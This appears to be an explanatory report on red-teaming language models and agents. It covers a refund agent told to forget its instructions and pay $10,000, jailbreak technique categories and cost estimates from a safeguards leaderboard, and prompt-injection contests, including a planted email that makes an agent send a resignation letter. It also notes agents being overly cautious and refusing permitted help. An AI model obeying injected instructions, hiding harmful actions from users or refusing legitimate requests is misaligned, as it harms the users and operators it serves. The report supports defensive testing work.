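# Testing AI systems for weaknesses, and what happens when they fail

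## How testing and fallbacks work

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Armed forces and computer-security teams did this long before AI developers began doing it to language models and to agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Red-teaming can reveal weaknesses but cannot show that none remain. Careful operators therefore also prepare a fallback, which is what the system does instead when its main model fails or may be failing. Some laws and technical standards now call for both testing and fallbacks.

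A shop's customer-service agent is a good example because it is simple and researchers have attacked it often. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, consults the refund policy and can issue a refund. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) includes the code for such an agent and an example of the kind of attack it has to withstand, in which a customer whose $149 order arrived damaged tells the agent to forget its instructions and refund $10,000.

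### Vulnerabilities and ordinary failures

If the agent pays the $10,000, it has a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone make it behave in a way its operator meant to prevent. A failure is any departure from intended behaviour, with or without an attacker. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the ordinary failures found in customer-service tests: agents give wrong information, break policy, leave transactions unfinished or misread what the customer wants. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a failure without an attacker at the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap. A typo in an email made a small price rise look like more than a doubling, and when a customer asked about it, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price.

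An agent can fail at its task without the attack on it succeeding. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) describe a customer who tries to cancel a non-cancellable flight, but the agent gets the software call wrong and the booking stands. Their tests at IBM therefore count an attack as successful only when the agent carries out the specific forbidden action. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of simulated retail agents, defines failure more broadly. It also counts cases where the agent blocks the fraud but is then overly cautious and refuses something the customer was entitled to. Failure rates under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

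### A red-team exercise, step by step

**Threat model.** The team first writes down who the attacker is, what that person can reach and what they want. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the template Microsoft's red team uses, which covers the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The paper advises starting from the impact and working backwards. For the refund agent, the impact is money leaving the shop, and the actor might be any customer using the chat. If the agent also reads web pages or attachments, an outsider could hide instructions in them, an attack called prompt injection. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users with no hostile intent, and thinks harmful output is probably worse when such a user triggers it by accident.

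The attacker's knowledge also matters. Nakash and colleagues gave their simulated attackers the airline's or shop's whole policy, while Hashemi Rad and colleagues let theirs see only the agent's replies. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams often give too little attention to what the attacker knows, test the model alone, and ignore easier ways to achieve the same goal.

**Access.** Someone then decides which version of the system testers get. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. Testing a model without its safeguards gives early warning of what it can do, but shows little about how safe the finished product will be. Only the released product has every protection in place, including user monitoring, and by then the public also has access to it.

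People can write attacks by hand, or software can generate them. Automated attacks usually involve three parts, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026): a model that attacks, the target, and a model that judges the result. Nakash and colleagues split the attacker into separate components to identify the relevant policy, invent a false story, list the facts to withhold, and hold the conversation. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ran both the attacker and the airline agent, the attacker got the agent to take a forbidden action in 70.0% of single attempts. A simulated customer who made the same requests without a strategy succeeded in 42.5%.

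Newer models do better but still fail often. In Hashemi Rad and colleagues' basic set of attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 28% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 36% of the time, using their broad count of failures. These rates rose to 42% and 51% in a further set, where the customer first made an honest, unrelated request in the same conversation.

**Grading.** An agent can refuse a payment in its reply and still make it, so graders need to check whether money moved. Hashemi Rad and colleagues compare the shop's final database with the correct final state, and use a judging model only for differences in wording. Two people who checked 100 of the model's decisions agreed with it 91% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues find model judges adequate for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but unreliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where they bring in specialists.

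The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, or the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts works. Nakash and colleagues ran each scenario *n* = 4 times, counted the *c* runs that succeeded, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If one of four runs succeeds, the estimated success rate is 25% for one attempt, 50% for two and 100% for four. Across all the airline scenarios, the rate rose from 70.0% for one attempt to 85.0% for four. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more broadly that such rates can be compared only if they are based on a defined threat model.

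Ahmad and colleagues write that testers at OpenAI usually record the exchange, its category, a risk level and the reasons for that level. For a refund agent, the risk level depends on more than the size of a single payout. A trick that yields $10 and works for any customer, thousands of times a night, may deserve a higher rating than a $10,000 payout that requires a stolen staff login.

To stop an agent from issuing refunds above the order total, Saboo and Dong put the limit in ordinary code between the agent and the database, where persuasion has no effect. The limit could instead go in the agent's standing instructions, but they call such instructions soft constraints because an attacker can persuade the model to ignore them. Nakash and colleagues' results support this view. Reminding agents of the relevant policy before every reply helped at first, but attackers still succeeded in more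 than 80% of scenarios within four attempts.

Checks written in fixed code also miss some failures. A check that blocks a $10,000 refund on a $149 order will still approve a $149 refund for a customer who lied about the damage. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested such checks on six models, the average failure rate fell only from about 39% to 31%.

**Retest.** The team then reruns the old attacks to check that the repair works and keeps working, which software engineers call a regression test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every successful attack into an automatic test that each new version must pass before release. Saboo and Dong's set includes three cases that the code must block and one legitimate $149 refund that it must allow. Without the refund case, an agent that refuses everyone would pass. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of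 attack and repair, because a repair can be too specific to the original wording of an attack or can create a new weakness.

### Benchmarks, bounties, audits and monitoring

A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model, which makes models easy to compare but limits the test to harms that somebody has already thought of. Red-teaming takes more human effort and can find new ones. The two overlap in practice. *TACT-Bench*, for example, is a benchmark with an attacker that adapts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed scope or criteria for the term "red-teaming".

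In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays for each valid one. They choose where to look, so coverage is patchy, but they look in places the company did not. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes a researcher who earned over $50,000 from flaws in customer-service chatbots. One flaw let him use the feature that emails customers a chat transcript to send phishing messages from the company's own address. A red team focused on refunds could easily have missed it.

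An audit compares evidence with a stated requirement, and the auditor may never attack the system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a process suited to auditing. Developers state what their safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether the evidence and plan are enough. The institute wants third parties to collect some of the evidence or to judge it. Live monitoring tracks how real customers use the system after release. It can detect attacks that no tester imagined, but only once they are under way.

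### Why a result expires

A red-team result applies to one model, with one set of tools, against the attacks that people knew at the time. If a shop upgrades the model, instructions that worked last month may fail, since a new version can respond differently to the same words. If the shop starts letting the agent pay refunds onto gift cards, the agent has a new way to pay out money that nobody has tested. The result can also become outdated when the shop changes nothing. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points to new software for building agents and new ways round safeguards, both from third parties.

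Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings on an early version may be useless to the developer, because the updated system no longer has the weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that securing AI systems is never finished, and that the realistic aim is making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it.

### The three parts of a fallback

Every fallback needs a detector, a switch and a destination. The detector flags when something has gone wrong or might have. For the refund agent, it could be a rule that compares the refund with the order total, or a safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system that checks the conversation for anything that looks dangerous. The switch is the code that responds to the flag by taking the decision away from the main model, and the destination is whatever happens instead.

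The shop has several fallbacks. It can suspend the agent, as Who Gives A Crap did. It can hand the conversation to a simpler system, such as a web form that accepts only standard returns. It can go back to an earlier version of the agent, which engineers call rollback, but this helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. Or it can pass the case to staff, which researchers call deferral. Staff are slow and expensive, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues do not consider an agent trustworthy if it hands customers to a human when it had a permitted way to help them. The guards they tested block only the forbidden action and send the agent an explanation and a permitted next step, so the conversation can continue.

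Detectors and switches break too. If the classifier crashes, the shop can either hold every refund until it recovers (failing closed) or let every refund through (failing open). One of the guards in *TACT-Bench*, a language model that checks each proposed action, fails open when the check runs into an error. This does no damage in a simulated shop, but in a real one, an attacker who found a way to crash the checker could bypass it. Failing open might still be reasonable for a $5 refund, where delay annoys many honest customers and fraud costs little.

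Holding every payment puts the agent in a safe state, in which the operator can expect it to do little harm. The shop may not need to go that far. If the agent can no longer make payments but still answers questions about deliveries, it shows graceful degradation, which means losing some capability without doing harm or losing everything.

A shop can stop issuing refunds when its system fails because customers can still be refunded later. An aircraft in flight or a hospital ventilator can't safely stop, so its fallback has to be ready at the moment of failure and keep the essential function going, perhaps less well. That fallback needs the same testing as the main system. Even the shop can safely pause refunds only for a while, because after some weeks it is withholding money it owes its customers.

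### The detector's threshold

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent handles 10,000 requests and fails on 1% of them, or 100. The detector catches 90 of these failures and sends them to a fallback, such as a web form or a clerk. The 10 it misses all cause harm, and so do 2% of the fallbacks, because web forms and hurried clerks also make mistakes. The total is about 12 harmful outcomes (10 + 1.8), compared with 100 without a fallback.

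The detector also makes mistakes about the other 9,900 requests. If it flags 3% of them, 297 customers with nothing wrong get the slower or weaker service. These false positives outnumber the 90 real failures it flags by more than three to one. A clerk who receives all 387 flagged cases will soon learn that most are fine, and may then check them less carefully and miss real failures.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the switch acts. A lower threshold catches more failures and flags more good requests. Suppose the same detector could run at two other settings:

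| Threshold | Failures caught, of 100 | Good requests flagged, of 9,900 | Harm, counting fallbacks after real failures only | Harm, if needless fallbacks also go wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 50 (0.5%) | 31 | 32 |
| Middle | 90 | 297 (3%) | 12 | 18 |
| Low | 98 | 1,485 (15%) | 4 | 34 |

If needless fallbacks only annoy people, the low threshold is the safest, and the shop has to decide how many annoyed customers it will accept. If each fallback has a 2% risk of causing harm, the low threshold is the worst of the three. Each extra failure caught then prevents 0.98 of a harmful outcome, and each extra false positive adds 0.02, so lowering the threshold reduces harm only if it adds fewer than 49 false positives per extra failure caught. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds about 12, and moving from the middle to the low one adds about 149.

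Hashemi Rad and colleagues report a similar result. The guard that used a language model to check actions cut Claude Opus 4.8's failure rate from 28.2% to 25.3%, but the agent's combined score also fell, from 66.4% to 63.7%. That score gives credit for refusing an attack only in proportion to the agent's success on related honest requests.

The calculations also assume that failures are random, but an attacker can keep trying. Against a detector that misses one attack in ten, at least one of ten independent attempts would get through about 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. Nakash and colleagues measured a 70.0% success rate for one attempt, which would imply 99% after four independent attempts. The measured rate after four was 85.0%, presumably because the attack fails every time in some scenarios. Repetition still helps the attacker, so a shop that sets its threshold from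 the behaviour of ordinary customers should also limit how often each customer can make requests.

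## FAR.AI's comparison of four models' safeguards

Developers mostly test their own models with their own attacks, so outsiders can't tell from the published results whose safeguards are stronger. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, ran the same set of attacks on four leading models: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI.

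The team looked for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can reuse it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini and none on the other two models.

### Assembling the attacks

The attacks combine 67 techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for instance inside a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 add supporting material such as a false claim of authority, 17 disguise the request by encoding it or turning it into an image, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. Most of the techniques come from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. The team usually rewrote what it found, because developers tend to block the exact wording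 of a well-known attack while the underlying trick still works.

An attack uses one of the 23 carriers, any selection of the supporting material, at most one disguise and sometimes a follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. Software picked 1,000 of them at random. One experienced red-teamer then put together 500 more, choosing everything except the carrier based on what tends to work. Both sets covered the carriers evenly.

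### Requests and grading

FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the stated reason for asking, and two outside specialists reviewed each of these. The other half state a harmful aim openly.

The team first sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Claude answered none of the 360, GPT and Gemini answered one each, and Grok answered 15. When asked to classify the requests, the models labelled nearly all of them as harmful. Because the models could recognise the danger, a successful jailbreak shows that the safeguards failed.

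Testing 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team used three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. They then tried it on 24 new requests and kept it if it worked on at least 12. Finally, they tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 54 of them, or 75%.

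Three automated graders, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, judged the replies. One scored how fully the reply complied, another whether it stayed on the attacker's goal, and the third how much of a list of harmful details it contained. A reply had to pass all three to count as a jailbreak. FAR.AI staff checked the graders against 600 replies they had labelled by hand. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

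That miss rate makes the high pass mark even harder to reach. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the graders to score it at 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The miss rate for the two stronger developers is unknown, because a second review found no real jailbreaks among the sample's 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models.

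### Random and expert-guided search

| Model | Random attacks that were universal, of 1,000 | Expert attacks that were universal, of 500 | Total | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. The totals depend heavily on the mix of expert and random attacks. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the rates were 46% and 1.8%.

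The two searches ranked the weak points almost identically across the ten combinations of domain and weaker model (rank correlation 0.93), and the expert found no new kinds of weakness. Experience mainly helped the expert leave out techniques that have no effect or hinder the attack.

Biology was the exception for both weaker models, as random search found no universal jailbreak there. Their services also blocked plain requests most often in biology, stopping at least 97% for Gemini and 80% for Grok before the model produced an answer. Gemini's service blocked almost none in the other domains. This suggests that separate filters account for much of the resistance to jailbreaks, but they can't account for all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every chemical attack even though OpenAI's service blocked under 3% of plain chemical requests.

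### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI calculated the $58 figure for Grok and the $278 figure for Gemini by dividing what it had spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. In its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI claims that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. The technical results don't support this, because $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

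An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten versions of the same trick are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for a hypothetical attacker who takes candidate attacks in random order, gives each a quick test, thoroughly tests those that pass, and stops at the first to pass both tests.

**Attempts per candidate.** The screen uses 8 requests, and a candidate survives if at least 4 work. The full test uses 103 requests, including the 8 from the screen. The 103 comes from a standard formula for telling an 85% success rate from a 75% one. If a share $\bar{s}$ of candidates survives the screen, the attacker makes an average of $8 + 95\bar{s}$ attempts per candidate. If 5% survive, the average is 12.75.

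Each candidate $v$ has a probability $w_v$ of passing both the screen and the full test. For the full test, success rates of 50% or less count as zero, and rates of 90% or more count as 100%. An attacker with $N$ candidates can expect to try about $N/\sum_v w_v$ of them before one succeeds. For example, if there are 1,000 candidates and their probabilities add up to 20, the attacker can expect to try about 50.

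**Near-copies.** For every pair of candidates, the estimate takes the number of techniques they share and divides it by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique common to all candidates. This overlap, $\rho_{uv}$, is 1 for identical combinations and 0 for combinations with nothing in common. The redundancy factor is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{u,v} w_u w_v \rho_{uv}}{\sum_v w_v^2}$$

Ten equally good jailbreaks with no overlap give $r = 1$, and ten identical ones give $r = 10$. With an average price of $\bar{c}$ per attempt, the whole estimate is

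$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,(8 + 95\bar{s}) \cdot \frac{N}{\sum_v w_v} \cdot r$$

If an attempt costs 2 cents and $r$ is 3, the figures above give 0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 3, or about $38.

On this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini, leaving out biology. An attacker who skips the screen pays far more, up to $954 on Grok and $6,200 on Gemini. The ranking is much more reliable than the dollar figures, because Grok was the cheapest and Gemini the second cheapest at every setting the team tried.

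The correction for near-copies is open to question. Someone drawing at random from FAR.AI's own pool finds a working attack just as quickly whether or not the ten that work are near-copies. Multiplying the cost by ten makes more sense for an attacker whose collection contains that trick only once. The corrected figure is a better measure of how many separate weaknesses a model has than of what an attacker would spend. The correction can only raise the estimated cost, so any change it makes will make the weaker models look better.

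### What zero successes prove

Finding nothing in 1,000 tries limits how common working attacks can be. If a share $p$ of all possible attacks works, the chance that $n$ independent random tries all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no success is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 random attacks, the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%, which would still allow 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The bound is looser for any single carrier technique because each appeared in only about 43 random attacks, and 3/43 is about 7%. The expert didn't draw their 500 attacks at random, so those attacks don't tighten the bound. They are still good evidence for comparing the models, since the same 500 attacks produced 231 universal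 jailbreaks on Gemini and none on Claude or GPT.

Timm and colleagues use the same constant differently. When they find no universal jailbreak, they set the sum of the probabilities, $\sum_v w_v$, to 3 and convert the result into dollars, which gives the $14,200. They say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, if a universal jailbreak exists. This claim is too strong, because the calculation gives a minimum for the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If exactly 0.3% of attacks worked, the average search would take about 333 candidates, but about 63% of attackers would succeed within that number.

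The $14,200 figure also can't be used to rank the models whose safeguards held, because it is effectively the upper limit of what the test could measure. It is the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which no attack succeeded, including biology for Grok and Gemini. It is also the same for the attacker who skips the screen, even though that attacker's costs are several times higher in the other combinations.

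These results apply only to the kinds of attack in the pool. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which work better against strong safeguards but cost more to run. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every system tested had eventually been broken, though the time needed for some had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's own testers got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI repaired the weakness before releasing the model.

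### Is the ecosystem as safe as its weakest model?

FAR.AI subtitled its launch post "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". The reasoning is that an attacker will try another model if one refuses. This is plausible, and it means that a company's safeguards protect the public less than its own tests suggest.

But an attacker who switches models is limited to what the new model can do. NIST, the US standards institute, published an evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. If only Kimi's safeguards fail, strong safeguards on the more capable models still prevent the worst attacks. A more accurate slogan would be that the public's exposure depends on the most capable model whose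 safeguards fail in the domain that matters to the attacker.

FAR.AI's results don't show how capable that is. The graders checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but nobody checked whether they were correct or how much they would help a real attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted severity ratings that put the attacker's gain in capability first, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their developers' flagship models, so they are probably closer to the best model than Kimi is, and the slogan fits them better.

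### A floor, with limits

FAR.AI published the results together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found attack of the tested kinds reliably gets harmful help in the five domains. Other developers already use defences that would meet it, including filters on requests and replies, and monitors that check the model's reasoning or internal signals. Failing is much more informative than passing, because it means the developer has left out protection its competitors have. FAR.AI states in the launch post that its results are no "certificate of safety".

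The prices also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are useful for comparing models but are poor estimates of what a criminal would pay. The tests covered only chat, without software tools. Claude Fable 5's service blocked 100% of the 360 harmful requests when they were sent without a jailbreak, but the tests included no harmless requests, so the leaderboard doesn't show how many of those it would also block.

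FAR.AI is not a complete outsider either. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, the group's head, describes how it tests unreleased models for many of the leading developers. This work gives its staff useful experience, but a developer that has already repaired weaknesses FAR.AI found may do better on a test that FAR.AI designs. OpenAI had made such repairs to GPT-5. The repairs would be a real improvement in security, though perhaps a narrower one than the ranking suggests.

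### Old attacks on new versions

Two months before the leaderboard, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked on 100% of requests without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two of the team's own attacks took 45 and 150 minutes to prepare and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

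Regression tests are meant to catch this kind of failure. If DeepSeek had kept a file of the public jailbreaks for V3.2 and run them on V4-Pro before release, it would have found the failure with little effort. V4-Pro would have had a perfect score on a test limited to direct requests. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because DeepSeek can still add filters to its own service but can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

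Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak that testers find into a reusable template so that later tests cover many versions of it, because a fix may block only the original wording.

Rerunning the same attacks also shows when an update helps in only one domain. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, and random search found more overall. A single safety score could have hidden the gain in biology or the lack of progress elsewhere.

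FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but on 11 November 2026 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave only the July results for the original four models. The leaderboard itself may be more current than the post. Newer models had appeared by 11 November. Later that month, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a separate public comparison with chemical and biological scores for 54 models, listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

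## Repeated attacks on agents that read untrusted content

FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and sent them to chat models as a user would. Strangers can also attack an agent that browses the web or reads email by hiding instructions in the pages or messages it reads. NIST calls this kind of prompt injection agent hijacking. The user does nothing wrong and may never see the instructions.

Such instructions are already on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) covers searches for them by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google used an archive of 2 to 3 billion pages a month and found that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found a page with full details of a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Other hidden instructions were pranks or harmless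 advice, and neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Software joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the web page into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to follow instructions in some parts and treat the rest as information. But this training only creates a tendency, and the same network processes every token, so a cleverly written passage on a web page can still change what the agent does next.

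Databases used to have a similar problem, in which a customer could type a command into a form and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Today's language models have no equivalent step. Adding one would be difficult because people often want agents to act on what they read. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the accountant's email says, the agent has to follow only those instructions in the email that the accountant wrote and the user would accept.

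In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader objected in the comments that the research he linked to concerns jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. That may be so, but companies are deploying agents built on the current kind. Forcepoint points out that the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only summarise pages is much less useful to an attacker than one that can send email or make payments.

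### The 2025 public competition

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack agents built on 22 language models. The organisers hid the models' names and released, in four waves, 44 harmful actions for contestants to get the agents to take. In one scenario, a contestant playing the user got a medical assistant to break its privacy rules and leak a patient's data through a software tool. The competition included both attacks typed into the chat and instructions hidden in data.

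Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attack attempts, of which 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's contests, Zou gives the success rate as 100%, meaning that contestants eventually broke every agent. According to a summary by Towards AI, nearly all of the agents in the 2025 competition broke within 10 to 100 attempts.

The 3.4% is a poor estimate of how easily any one agent breaks, because contestants chose their own targets and a competition for $171,800 in prizes encourages people to try half-formed ideas and reuse what works. The results are better evidence that a persistent attacker will succeed.

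Zou also reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks transferred from one model to others. Attackers can therefore develop an injection on an open-weight model, where no company is monitoring them, and then try it on a commercial agent. Transfer also helps testers, who can collect the winning attacks and run them on models built after the contest.

In a follow-up competition, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, tested only attacks that hide instructions in content. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user, a realistic requirement because a user who notices something odd can stop the agent. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded,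 and every model failed at least once.

### OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas

Developers keep changing their agents after contests end. OpenAI has tried to make testing continuous for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and send messages for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that acts as the attacker. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed.

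The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and can repeat the process several times before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the agent takes the harmful action.

OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent to resist the successful attacks, and engineers use the records to improve the safeguards around it. The new version becomes the next target. Outside attackers can't normally see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses first.

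In OpenAI's main example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. After the update, the agent detected the injection and warned the user. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

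The post gives no attack success rates from before and after retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much the loop helped. As The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes, OpenAI acknowledged at the time that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Figures from Anthropic, quoted by Schneier on Security, put the attack success rate within 15 attempts at 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests may not include the extra safeguards in OpenAI's own products, but they show almost no gain in the underlying model between the two versions.

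A loop like this can also go wrong if the attacker keeps finding the same weakness. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two published attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

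The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with the most effective attack hijacking it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. Part of that gap could be luck, and the researchers had picked those 40 tasks because they were easy to break. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

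They say this happens because an attack tool that finds a successful trick tends to keep using it. Both tools check for variety by comparing wording, but RL-Hammer learned to pass this check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for a technique it has not used before. The number of attacks a developer has trained against is therefore a poor measure of how well its agent will resist a new one.

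### Retesting published defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks they adapted to each one.

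Their automated attacks all follow roughly the same loop. Software proposes candidate attacks, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and uses the best to produce the next batch. The team used three versions. One uses the target model's gradients, which show how small changes to the text would affect the output. Another trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and the third has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

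Most of the 12 defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Under adaptive attack, the rate was above 90% for most of them:

- **Prompting defences** add reminders or mark out the untrusted text. Attackers got past them 95% to 99% of the time.
- **Training defences** teach the model to resist known attacks, and failed 96% to 100% of the time.
- **Filters** are separate models that look for injections. Three of the four failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.
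- **Hidden checks** rely on something the attacker doesn't know. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that stay the same. It failed 76% of the time, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

These percentages are for attackers with plenty of time and computing power, and some of the methods need access to the model's internals, so they don't predict how often a casual attacker would succeed. But they show that the original tests measured resistance to old attacks, which is a much easier standard to meet.

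PIPETTE's results have the same gap on a smaller scale. Off-the-shelf injections worked less than 0.5% of the time on agents trained with it, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. This is still a good result, especially as the protected Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%). PromptGuard, one of the filters in the 2025 retest, blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE under one attack, but it also discarded the documents that contained them, and the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

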